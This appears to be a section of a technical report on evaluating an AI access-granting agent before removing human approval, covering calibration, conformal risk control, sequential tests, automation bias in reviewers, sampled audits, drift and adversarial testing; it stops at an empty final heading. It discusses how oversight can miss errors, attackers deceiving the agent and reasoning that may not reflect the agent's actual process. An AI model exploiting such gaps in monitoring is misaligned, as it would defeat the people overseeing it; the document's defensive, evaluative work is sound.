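Another way to measure confidence is to run the agent several times on the same request and see how often it gives the same answer. If nine runs in ten return "grant", the score is 0.9. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. An agent that misreads a request once will probably misread it in every run, and comparing different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten runs also can't produce a score between 0.9 and 1, and it would take about 300 identical answers to show that the agent would answer differently less than 1% of the time.

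Any of these scores may be less accurate on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls* combined repeated runs with stated confidence and measured a calibration error of about 18 points on questions like those in the model's training data and 31 points on others. Retraining the model reduced the errors to about 10 and 18 points. A vendor's calibration figures may therefore not hold for a particular customer.

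### When a decision takes several steps

An identity agent often has to find the requester in the directory, look up her role, list her existing access and read the policy before it decides. Suppose each of five steps is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five steps will be right about 90% of the time. If the errors always occur in the same cases, all five will be right 98% of the time. Scores for the individual steps can't show which figure is closer, so an agent can be well calibrated at each step and badly calibrated about the final decision. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and find in real agent records that errors at different steps are linked.

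They also tested confidence scores from four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. If an agent pulls up the wrong Ines at the first step, its later steps may be consistent and look certain. And if the directory lists a job she left two years ago, the agent can't discover this by examining its own confidence, because the error is in the data.

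### A threshold with no wrong grants

The phone-permission study shows how confidence thresholds can appear to eliminate dangerous errors. Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's privacy statement and required 100% confidence to allow a request but only 50% to deny one. With these thresholds, the model handled 64.3% of the requests, and 70.4% of those decisions matched the user's. It never allowed a request that the user had denied.

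That amounts to no wrong grants in about 9,400 decisions. If all of these decisions had been grants, and independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of roughly 1 in 3,100. But the study's other figures suggest that hardly any were. Participants denied 56% of requests. Without thresholds, the model wrongly allowed 10.43% of all requests and wrongly denied 19.15%, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction and addition:

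| Share of all requests | User allowed | User denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model allowed | 24.9% | 10.4% | 35.3% |
| Model denied | 19.2% | 45.6% | 64.7% |
| Total | 44% | 56% | 100% |

The model denied about 64.7% of requests, and about 70.4% of those denials (45.6 / 64.7) matched the user's decision. Both numbers are almost identical to the coverage and accuracy with the thresholds. When a model chooses between two answers, the one it prefers has a probability of at least 50%, so the threshold for denials stops practically none of them. The 100% threshold apparently stops nearly every grant, which is why the model made no wrong grants.

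This is calculated from rounded percentages, so a few automatic grants may remain. They would provide little evidence, since even 15 grants without an error leave an upper bound of 18% on the error rate.

The thresholds didn't improve accuracy either, which was about 70.4% with or without them. About 30% of the agent's grants and about 30% of its denials went against users' wishes, so handing the grants to users made the remaining automatic decisions no more reliable. Users still had to decide more than a third of the requests.

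The company with 10,000 access requests would do even worse with the same approach. Its agent would refuse 280 requests, 40 of them wrongly, and people would have to decide the other 9,720. The company could truthfully report that automation had caused no wrong grants, but the agent would have decided only 2.8% of requests and granted none. A tester should therefore report wrong grants per automatic grant, along with the number of automatic grants. If there are no automatic grants, the rate is 0 / 0, which shows that the agent's ability to grant access correctly has not been tested.

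### How much coverage a higher accuracy costs

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied the related decision of whether a personal assistant may share a user's data with another program. They asked 205 people about requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. For the prediction test they kept only the "always share" and "never share" answers, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Dropping the less definite answers probably made the task easier.

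The system combined two methods. OpenAI's o3-mini language model used a person's earlier decisions and some background about the person to predict their next decision, with a confidence score. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, predicted the decision from the choices of people with similar preferences. o3-mini also received the filter's most confident predictions as evidence.

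| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The combined system's 94.4% applies to only about a quarter of requests. The system made no prediction on the other 74.1%. Both figures appear in the same sentence of the study's introduction, so a hurried reader could mistake 74.1% for the coverage.

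People allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so always sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time. The combined system was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%, when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions. With past decisions on one to four queries, its accuracy was 77.7%. An agent that learns from individual histories will have the same difficulty with new employees, who also make many of the requests.

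The system would have been about 82% accurate on the requests it passed over, based on the published averages, compared with 94% on those it was confident about. Its confidence score is therefore useful, but it falls far short of cleanly separating safe cases from unsafe ones. Collaborative filtering alone was the weakest method overall, yet it was more accurate than the system on the requests it was confident about, and it was confident about a slightly larger share. A company that picks its agent by overall accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one for acting only when confident. However, collaborative filtering can't make predictions about kinds of data it has never seen.

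The average also doesn't show how widely accuracy varied between kinds of data. The combined system was 100% accurate on hobbies and fitness goals but only 59.1% accurate on payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. With a confidence threshold, such a system would probably automate many harmless decisions and few sensitive ones. That may be a sensible use, but the 94.4% is then a better estimate of its accuracy on requests about hobbies than on requests about bank accounts.

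One in 18 confident predictions was still wrong. If half those errors were wrong grants, they would make up nearly 3% of the automated decisions, well above the illustrative limit of 1% for access to an ordinary business application.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Designers often pick a threshold because it works well in a trial. The agent in *ReDAct* (2026) acts when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise hands the step to a larger model. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) objects that *ReDAct* sets this threshold by rule of thumb, and that raw uncertainty scores need explicit calibration before they can support a guarantee.

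Conformal risk control supplies a guarantee without assuming that the scores are calibrated. The company needs n requests with reference decisions, which the developers haven't used to build or adjust the agent. It then chooses α, the highest average rate of wrong automatic grants it will accept, and takes the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(wrong automatic grants among the n requests + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

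The added 1 counts the next request as an error. Suppose the company has 999 labelled requests and sets α at 1%. The left side must be no more than 10 / 1,000, so the agent may make at most nine wrong automatic grants. If it would make 14 at a threshold of 0.90, nine at 0.95 and four at 0.99, the company chooses 0.95.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) sets out the general form. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises. The labelled requests and the next one must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are drawn independently from the same mix of requests. The average loss on the next request is then at most α. This guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the threshold may then have to be so high that the agent rarely acts.

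Even with no errors in the sample, the left side of the formula is 1 / (n + 1), so the company needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled requests before the method allows any automation. That is 99 requests for a limit of 1 in 100 and 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The rule of three requires about three times as many because it gives 95% confidence in the result, whereas conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average.

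The guarantee also limits wrong automatic grants as a share of all requests, including those sent to people. Nine wrong grants among 999 requests meet the 1% limit whether the agent granted 900 requests automatically or only 90, but they make up 1% of its automatic grants in the first case and 10% in the second. A company could meet the guarantee and still have the problem that the phone-permission figures did not show.

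Controlling the error rate per automatic grant is harder because it can rise with the threshold, as it did between 0.99 and 0.999 in the first table. Angelopoulos warns that the original method can then fail arbitrarily badly. His alternative chooses the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate among automated decisions is at most α, then adds an allowance for how unstable that choice is:

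allowance = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the number of places the threshold can move in the ranking by score when the tester leaves out one labelled case, and E[K] is its average. The tester can estimate E[K] by repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled data. With α at 1%, 999 labelled cases and an average K of 3, the allowance is about 0.6 percentage points, which raises the limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Angelopoulos applies this allowance directly to the automated decisions, but his proof bounds errors across all requests. A cautious tester would divide the allowance by the coverage, which gives a limit of about 2.2% for an agent that automates half of the requests.

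For rare errors, the allowance can be larger than the target. If α is 1 in 1,000 and the average K is only 1, the company needs about 20,000 labelled cases to reduce the allowance to a tenth of α, even with full coverage.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to decide how many possible answers to keep for each. If both "grant" and "refuse" remain, an identity agent would still have to ask a person. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also adds a fixed penalty for each case the system declines to decide, so a threshold that sends every case to people is penalized for each one.

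A simpler approach is often enough. The company picks a threshold using one set of labelled requests and tests it on another, because using the same set for both would favour a threshold that was merely lucky. If the agent makes no wrong automatic grants in the second set, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the chance that an automatic grant is wrong. To compare ten thresholds on the test set, the company can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing by luck instead of 5%. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, it then needs about 5,300 error-free grants instead of 3,000.

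### Why an average can fail for privileged requests

Conformal risk control limits the average error rate across all the labelled samples a company might have drawn, but the company has only one sample. Suppose many companies each use 999 labelled requests and a 1% limit, and their agents would exceed the limit without a threshold. Even if their true error rates average 1%, about one company in 20 will have a rate above 1.6% and won't know it. That hardly matters for mailing lists, but for privileged access a company would want high confidence that its own threshold keeps the error rate within the limit, which takes more data.

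The guarantee also averages over different kinds of request. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are for privileged access, and the company limits wrong automatic grants to 1 in 1,000 requests. The company can expect up to ten wrong grants, and the guarantee allows all ten to be for privileged access. The agent would then wrongly grant 5% of privileged requests while staying within its limit.

The company could give dangerous errors more weight by measuring loss in money. The method requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the company would divide each loss by the largest one it considers possible. If that is $5 million and the company will accept an average loss of $5 per request, α is one in a million. The company would then need at least 999,999 labelled requests before the agent could act on any request, and would still have to make a believable estimate of the dollar loss from every wrong grant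 in the sample.

A separate threshold for privileged requests is better, because errors on them are no longer averaged in with the results for routine requests. But then only privileged requests count towards the labelled sample. At the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000, the company needs at least 99,999 of them, which would take nearly 42 years to collect at 200 a month. Until then, the method sends every privileged request to a person, however confident the agent is.

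## Removing human approval in stages

Suppose a company wants its agent to grant requests for ordinary business applications, such as the sales database or the travel-booking tool. The agent would grant about 1,000 requests a month and send a person any request it would refuse, so the only error it could make alone is a wrong grant. At the illustrative loss of $500, the company can tolerate one more wrong grant per 100 than its reviewers make. It doesn't yet know how many they make, so it applies a stricter test and holds the agent's whole error rate to that limit.

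The company can take this decision class through five stages: replay of past cases, shadow mode, recommendation, action after approval, and action with a sampled audit. A person still decides or approves every real request in the first four, so the evidence for moving to the fifth has to come from those stages.

### Replay and shadow mode

In a replay, the agent decides old requests again. The company can run thousands in a day, so replay is a quick way to compare versions of an agent and reject hopeless ones. But the agent must see the records as they stood at the time of each request. If it checks Ines's first request for the payment system against today's directory, it will refuse because she is now listed in purchasing, although the request was proper when she made it. A later note on the ticket, such as "access removed, wrong team", could also reveal the answer.

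A model's accuracy is also often lower in outside tests than on its developer's own data. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a model from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. At a threshold that hospitals might use for alerts, the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis.

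In shadow mode, the agent processes current access requests using a directory that is only partly up to date, and only the tester sees its decisions. Experts can judge a random sample of the grants it would have made, which gives the company an upper bound on the rate of wrong grants.

Shadow mode also shows how well reviewers decide without the agent. The company should measure this before reviewers start seeing recommendations, because it will need the baseline to tell whether the agent helps them.

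Shadow mode can't show how people would react to the agent's decisions, however, because those decisions never take effect. Applicants can't learn which phrases get requests approved, and a wrong grant can't make the next one look normal. Shadow mode also doesn't show what would have happened if the requests that reviewers refused had been granted, or test whether the agent can add the right user to the right group, including when users share a name.

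### Why approvals are poor evidence

In the recommendation stage, reviewers see the agent's answer before they decide, which makes them poor judges of it. Even if they accept nearly all of 6,000 recommendations over six months, the company can't assume that each accepted recommendation was correct. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

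Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing reviewers a model's answers first can distort an accuracy figure. They asked online workers to label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. When workers labelled the excerpts unaided, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of those labels, depending on how the screen presented them.

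The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human answers. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the answers of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its text suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. The workers with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

Labelling themes is subjective, and online workers may be easier to sway than specialists, but specialists can be swayed too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced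 ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the drop may be larger or smaller with a real product.

Reviewers also catch some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The study had no comparison group working without AI suggestions, so some of these misses may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than automation bias. An access reviewer might similarly notice a misspelt name but miss that the policy doesn't allow the access.

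Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of the grants it recommends, twice the 1% limit, and reviewers catch 31% of the errors. If it recommends 1,000 grants a month, 20 are wrong and reviewers overturn about six of them. An error rate calculated from overrides would be 0.6%, which is under the limit, so the agent would qualify for more autonomy.

These experiments don't show how strong automation bias is among people who review access. Bono and colleagues included experienced identity administrators in their trial of Microsoft's agent, but they didn't measure overreliance. A company therefore has to measure automation bias among its own reviewers.

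### Blind review of a sample

Reviewers should decide a random sample of requests before seeing the agent's answer. They have to decide these requests anyway, so this adds little work. If the results will be used to justify removing approval, a second expert should judge the same cases, also without seeing the agent's answer. If the agent is wrong on 2% of its grants, a random sample of 300 grants will contain about six errors, and the experts will judge them without being influenced by the agent's recommendation.

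Blind review removes only the bias that comes from seeing the agent's answer. If the directory still lists Ines's old job, the experts may make the same mistake as the agent.

The company can also use random assignment to find out whether recommendations help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, proposes comparing people who work alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who also see the evidence behind it. It recommends recording how long decisions take, how often people correct the AI, and how serious the remaining errors are. If reviewers who see recommendations approve more wrong grants than reviewers who don't, the recommendation stage makes the company less safe while it lasts.

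Reviewers may misjudge whether the agent saves them time, so the time has to be measured. In a trial that Lobentanzer describes, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

The design of the review form also matters. When participants in Beck and colleagues' study had to supply the right figure after rejecting the AI's, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a company that worries mainly about wrongly granting access shouldn't let reviewers approve with one click while requiring a written reason to refuse. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a company that staffs its review team with the project's enthusiasts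 may overestimate the agent's accuracy.

### From approval to audit

Once the agent carries out approved requests, the company can check whether it does what the reviewer approved. Ordinary software can compare each approval with the directory and confirm that the right person received the right access with the right expiry date. The company can also practise reversing grants, but it learns little more about the agent's judgement, because reviewers still see the proposal before they approve it.

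In the last stage, the agent grants access by itself and experts audit a random sample afterwards. The company gets real outcomes for requests that reviewers might have refused, and it can see whether applicants change how they write their requests. But a wrong grant takes effect at once and stays in place until somebody finds it.

If auditors check a share s of grants, and k of the grants are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong grant is:

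1 − (1 − s)^k

If the audit samples 5% of grants and ten grants are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Ten wrong grants in 1,000 is the company's limit, so the audit of an agent at that limit would find no errors in about six months out of ten.

| Share audited | Chance of finding at least one of ten wrong grants | Wrong grants left unexamined, on average |
|---|---|---|
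| 5% | 40% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 9 |
| 26% | 95% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every wrong grant they see. If they recognise only 80%, a 5% audit works like a 4% audit, and the chance falls to 34%.

Even the 26% audit leaves most of the wrong grants in place. The company can therefore use a sampled audit to estimate the error rate, but it needs another way to limit the harm from grants outside the sample.

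The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many grants the auditors check, not on what percentage they check. A 1% upper bound on the error rate requires 300 error-free cases. Auditing 50 grants a month would take six months to reach that number, while a 5% audit of a decision class with 100 grants a month would take five years. The company should choose the number of cases first and calculate the percentage from it.

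### Time to Trust

Gartner's Time to Trust is the time an organisation takes to reduce its reliance on human oversight to an acceptable threshold set in advance. Delinea, which sells identity-security software, reports this definition in its blog post *From human approval to governed autonomy* (2026). Gartner treats the fall in oversight as a sign of growing trust. For example, if a company decides that people should approve no more than 20% of application requests, and reaches that level after seven months, its Time to Trust is seven months.

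Delinea applies the idea to its own product, Iris AI, which compares the reason an applicant gives with help-desk tickets and other context. Customers can have Iris AI leave the final decision to a person or, in scenarios they define, grant or deny access automatically. It evaluates only the access requested and can't add to it. Delinea would start with low-risk requests from people and later extend the scheme to requests from AI agents. Administrators can confirm or correct the results, and Delinea expects this feedback to improve later decisions. But administrators would see the system's answer first, so automation bias could affect their feedback. The post gives no error rates for Iris AI.

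Falling oversight measures how much people rely on the agent, and they may rely on an unreliable one. An overworked team could reach the 20% threshold in two months and score better than a careful team that took eight months with the same agent.

People give an agent more control as they get used to it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites research by the AI company Anthropic on its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic calls this a "steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so granting more autonomy isn't necessarily careless. However, how often users skip approvals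 or interrupt the agent doesn't show its error rate.

One reply to the objection is that, in Delinea's account, the organisation sets the threshold for each workflow beforehand and Gartner says full autonomy is rarely the goal. Consistent with this, only 15% of the 360 managers responsible for business applications in a Gartner (2025) survey were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Ramnath (2026), in *Our takeaways from the Gartner® Hype Cycle for Agentic AI report*, quotes Gartner's view that such agents "are not ready for most enterprise use cases".

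The reply resolves only part of the objection. A threshold fixed in advance stops the company from changing its target to suit the results, and keeping some human approval limits how much the agent can get wrong. But if the threshold concerns only the amount of oversight, the company can meet it by requiring human approval for fewer requests. If 20% of requests require human approval, the company still needs to know the agent's error rate on the other 80%.

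Baumann's *Human in the Loop*, written after Gartner's 2026 data and analytics summit, instead describes Time to Trust as how quickly an agent accumulates enough evidence to justify relaxing controls. This version is much easier to defend, provided the evidence is about errors. The company would set a maximum error rate for each decision class, and the time would depend on how fast it could collect reference decisions. This might take a few months for application access, but it would take the 125 years calculated earlier for privileged access, so it would be sensible to keep human approval there.

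### Looking at the results more than once

A company that is collecting evidence will want to check it every month and promote the agent as soon as it passes. Suppose experts judge a fresh sample of 300 grants each month, and the company removes approval after the first month without an error. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing in any one month. Over a year, its chance of passing at least once is:

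1 − (1 − 0.049)^12 ≈ 45%

Each monthly test is sound by itself, but because the company gives each agent 12 attempts and ignores the failures, it would promote nearly half of the agents that are at the limit.

One correction is to divide the 5% risk among the planned checks, as with the ten thresholds earlier. With 12 checks, this requires 546 error-free grants a month instead of 300.

A sequential test usually needs fewer cases because it keeps all the evidence from month to month. The best-known kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The company compares two possibilities, such as an agent at the limit, with an error rate of 1%, and a good agent with an error rate of 0.2%. Each correct grant is slightly more likely to come from the good agent, and each wrong grant is much less likely to:

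correct grant: 0.998 / 0.99 ≈ 1.008
wrong grant: 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2

The company multiplies these ratios as cases come in and promotes the agent if the product reaches 20, which is 1 / 0.05. If the decisions are independent and the agent's error rate is 1% or more, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the company checks it after every case.

The test can be kept as a running score. The agent gains one point for each correct grant, loses 200 for each wrong one, and qualifies at 373 points. An agent that makes no mistakes needs 373 cases, compared with 300 in a test that checks the results only once. An agent that makes one mistake needs 574 cases, 573 of them correct. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% needs about 620 cases on average.

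However, some adequate agents will take a very long time to pass. An agent with a 0.5% error rate gains 199 points and loses 200 in an average run of 200 cases, so its score does not rise on average, even though its error rate is half the limit. If the company would accept such an agent, it should test an error rate of 1% against 0.5% instead and accept a longer test. It has to decide this before seeing any results.

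### Writing the rule down

The company can now write a rule for when the agent may stop waiting for approval and act subject to a sampled audit, and when it must go back to waiting for approval. The numbers suit this example and would differ for another decision class.

| Part of the rule | Application access |
|---|---|
| Decision class | Employees' requests for standard access to the applications on a fixed list. Privileged access and requests from contractors are outside it. |
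| Reference decision | Two experts judge each case without seeing the agent's answer or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. A grant with no settled answer counts as wrong. |
| Required upper bound | One wrong grant per 100 automatic grants, at 95% confidence. |
| Minimum sample | 373 blind-reviewed grants, plus 200 for each wrong one (and the wrong one itself), chosen at random over at least three months. None may be a case that developers used to adjust the agent. |
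| Audit rate after promotion | 100 random grants a month, or about 10%, reviewed in the same way. |
| Events that restore approval | Three wrong grants among the latest 300 audited; one wrong grant that gives privileged access; a month without a completed audit; a change of model or instructions, until the company has revalidated the agent. |
| Owner | A named manager in charge of application access, with a named deputy. Neither may work for the vendor or have a bonus that depends on automation. |

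The blind-reviewed grants can come from shadow mode or from hidden recommendations in the two stages after it, but ordinary approvals don't count. Two experts who each take five minutes per case would spend a combined 62 hours or so on 373 cases. At the earlier price of $6 per review, the monthly audit costs about $1,200, or $1.20 per automatic grant, close to the $1 for monitoring in the break-even calculation.

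Counting unsettled cases as wrong is deliberately harsh. If the company left them out, the agent could earn autonomy on easy requests and then use it on requests the experts couldn't decide.

An agent with an error rate of 0.2% has about a 2% chance of making three or more errors in 300 audited grants, while an agent with an error rate of 2% has a 94% chance. The company will check this trigger every month, so over several years it may demote a good agent by mistake. That risk is acceptable because restoring approval temporarily costs about $5 a request, whereas a bad agent would go on making wrong grants. For the same reason, software should restore approval automatically when one of the events occurs, but promotion should require the owner's signature.

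The rule still reacts slowly. At 100 audited grants a month, an agent that suddenly becomes wrong 2% of the time will usually take a month or two to produce three errors in the sample. By then it may have made 20 to 40 wrong grants. An agent that becomes wrong 20% of the time would trigger the rule within the first few dozen audited cases, provided that auditors review cases throughout the month.

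### What an auditor needs to see

According to Delinea, organisations can often explain after an incident what an agent did, but not why it was allowed to act alone at that moment. They need a separate record of each.

NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a blog post by the vendor Twine Security, recommends storing the inputs, policy checks, intermediate reasoning and final recommendation for every access decision that an agent influences. A company using the agent should save the inputs as they stood at the time and record which versions of the model, instructions and policy were in use. It should treat the agent's written reasoning with caution, since it may not describe how the agent reached its answer.

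Removing human approval changes how a security control works, so a company that follows NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, should record it at least as carefully as a change to a firewall. Under the catalogue, organisations review proposed changes for their security effects, document each decision and keep the records. Its control on audit records covers what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome and who was involved.

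For application access, the record should contain:

- the promotion rule, with proof that the company fixed it before the test began
- the list of requests from which it drew the sample, and the method it used to draw it
- each expert's original answer, the agent's answer and any ruling by the third expert
- every earlier attempt to qualify the agent, including versions that failed
- the calculation, the date on which approval ended, and the signature of the owner

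With these, an outside auditor can repeat the calculation. She might find 574 sampled grants, one of them wrong, and a final score of 373. If she also finds that the company had tested four earlier versions and reset the score to zero for each, she knows that the agent had five chances to pass by luck and that the risk of a false promotion could be as high as 23%.

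## When a past record stops being evidence

Every error estimate so far assumes that the same agent will go on deciding the same sort of requests. A formula in Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, shows what happens when that assumption fails. If t is the share of requests that belong to one type, and q is the agent's error rate on that type, then:

overall error rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

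Suppose 95% of application requests come from people settled in their jobs, and the agent gets 0.2% of these wrong. The other 5% come from people who have just changed jobs, and it gets 6% of those wrong because their records are often out of date. The overall error rate is 0.49%, well within the 1% limit for application access. Then a reorganisation raises job changers' share of requests to 40%, and the overall error rate rises to 2.5%.

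A change in the mix of requests is called data drift. The error rate for each type of request can also change, either because someone alters the agent or because the right answer to a request changes. A change in the right answer is called concept drift (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026). It is harder to notice than data drift because the requests look the same as before.

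### When the agent changes

When a company edits its agent's instructions, connects a new directory or moves to a newer model, it knows about the change and can test for its effects. But the model's provider can also change something without telling anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three faults in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, even though customers had changed nothing. The faults included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

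Chishti and colleagues also cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They present this as a change within one version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study openly compared different versions.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for undisclosed changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. The probabilities vary a little between requests, but a lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed the model or the equipment running it. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download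 and run.

The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But they watched those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one change per endpoint every 2.3 years. No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, and some may be false alarms. The researchers also set a high threshold for counting a change, so they probably missed small ones.

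At GPT-4.1's prices, this check costs about 14 cents a year, so a company has little reason to skip it if the provider supplies the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, supplied them. The check also can't show whether the agent's decisions have got worse. For example, a new model might treat a manager's name in a request as proof that the manager approved it. To catch that, the company can replay a fixed set of old requests every night, including some that name a manager who hadn't approved them, and look for changed answers.

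### When the organisation changes

Suppose Ines's company buys a rival. A controller is a senior accountant at her company but a factory machine operator at the rival. The agent finds "controller" in the combined directory and gives machine operators access to the accounts. The company could have caught this by checking the department, job title and application of incoming requests against the test sample. Software can then refer any request from a group missing from the sample to a person.

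Recalculating the error rate by putting the new mix into the formula requires a good estimate for each type of request, which the test rarely provides. If 5% of the 373 grants in the application-access test went to people who had just changed jobs, the test included only 19 such grants. Even if all 19 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for job changers would be 15%. Once they make 40% of requests, their errors alone could push the overall rate to 6%.

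Monitoring the mix of requests won't detect concept drift. Suppose management decides that purchasing staff may no longer approve suppliers. Requests for that right look the same as last month, but the agent should now refuse them. Only new reference decisions will show whether it does. The old test set also needs new answers, or an agent that follows the new policy will be marked wrong.

### Grants that justify more grants

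An agent that compares applicants with their colleagues can end up treating its own past approvals as evidence. Suppose four of 20 accounts clerks have the right to change suppliers' bank details, all for good reason, and the agent treats a right as normal if at least a quarter of an applicant's colleagues hold it. A fifth clerk who asks should be refused, because only four of 19 colleagues, or 21%, have the right. If the agent grants the request by mistake, the next applicant has five colleagues with the right, or 26%, and qualifies. Each further approval raises the percentage for the next applicant.

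A confidence threshold won't stop this, because an agent that relies on such comparisons becomes more confident as the mistake spreads. NHI Mgmt Group's *When does AI-driven access review become too risky to trust?* similarly warns that a model using outdated access records can confidently reinforce the wrong outcome, but it gives no measurements.

To find out how much an agent relies on its own grants, the company can run it twice on the same requests, once with those grants in the data about colleagues and once without them. Experts should examine any request that the agent approves only when its grants are included. This test requires a record of who or what granted each right. The company can also use that record to prevent the problem, by leaving the agent's grants out of the comparison until an expert has confirmed them. The experts should judge what access the clerk's job requires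 before they see what her colleagues have, or they may repeat the agent's mistake.

### Applicants who learn what works

People who request access also adapt. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are improper. The phrase "needed for quarter-end close" appears in 400 proper requests and one improper one, so about one in 400 requests with the phrase is improper. Then employees notice that these requests go through, and a helpful colleague adds the phrase to a template. It now appears in 800 proper requests and 25 improper ones, so one in 33 is improper. Requests with the phrase have become about 12 times as likely to be improper, although nobody lied on purpose.

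The company can look for wording that spreads quickly and audit more of the requests that contain it. It can also remove or reword the reason in old requests and see whether the agent changes its answer. If three words about quarter-end turn a refusal into a grant, the agent is relying on the wording when it should be checking the applicant's assigned work.

### Attackers choose their requests

An agent's error rate on ordinary requests is very weak evidence of how it will handle attackers, because attackers choose what to send. Suppose an agent is wrong on one request in 1,000 because it always gets one rare type of request wrong and every other type right. An attacker who discovers that type will succeed every time. An attacker who doesn't discover it can still keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and refusals have no consequences, 100 attempts give a 63%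 chance of at least one success.

In adversarial testing, skilled people try to deceive the agent under controlled conditions. This finds weaknesses that a random sample would almost never reveal. One successful deception proves a weakness exists, and the company can then fix it and add the case to its permanent tests.

A failure to break the agent is harder to interpret. The rule of three requires a random sample of the attempts that future attackers will make, and the testers could only try their own ideas. So 300 failed attempts don't show that attackers will succeed less than 1% of the time. An attacker with more time or a new technique may succeed at once.

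According to Salako and colleagues, the overall error rate in real use will be no higher than in a harder test if the test contains more of the types of case that cause most errors and each type has the same error rate in both. Such a test could give a valid bound for ordinary applicants, provided the testers know which types are hard. It doesn't work for attackers, because they can send only the hardest type or invent one that the test left out.

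Using two separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain to be found. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and two are on both lists. If all weaknesses were equally easy to find, there would be about 10 × 8 / 2 = 40 in total, of which the teams have found 16. But both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes 40 an underestimate. The company should therefore report what the testers found and how long they spent, without turning the result into an error rate. It also has to limit what a successful attacker could do with the agent.

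### Actions outside the task

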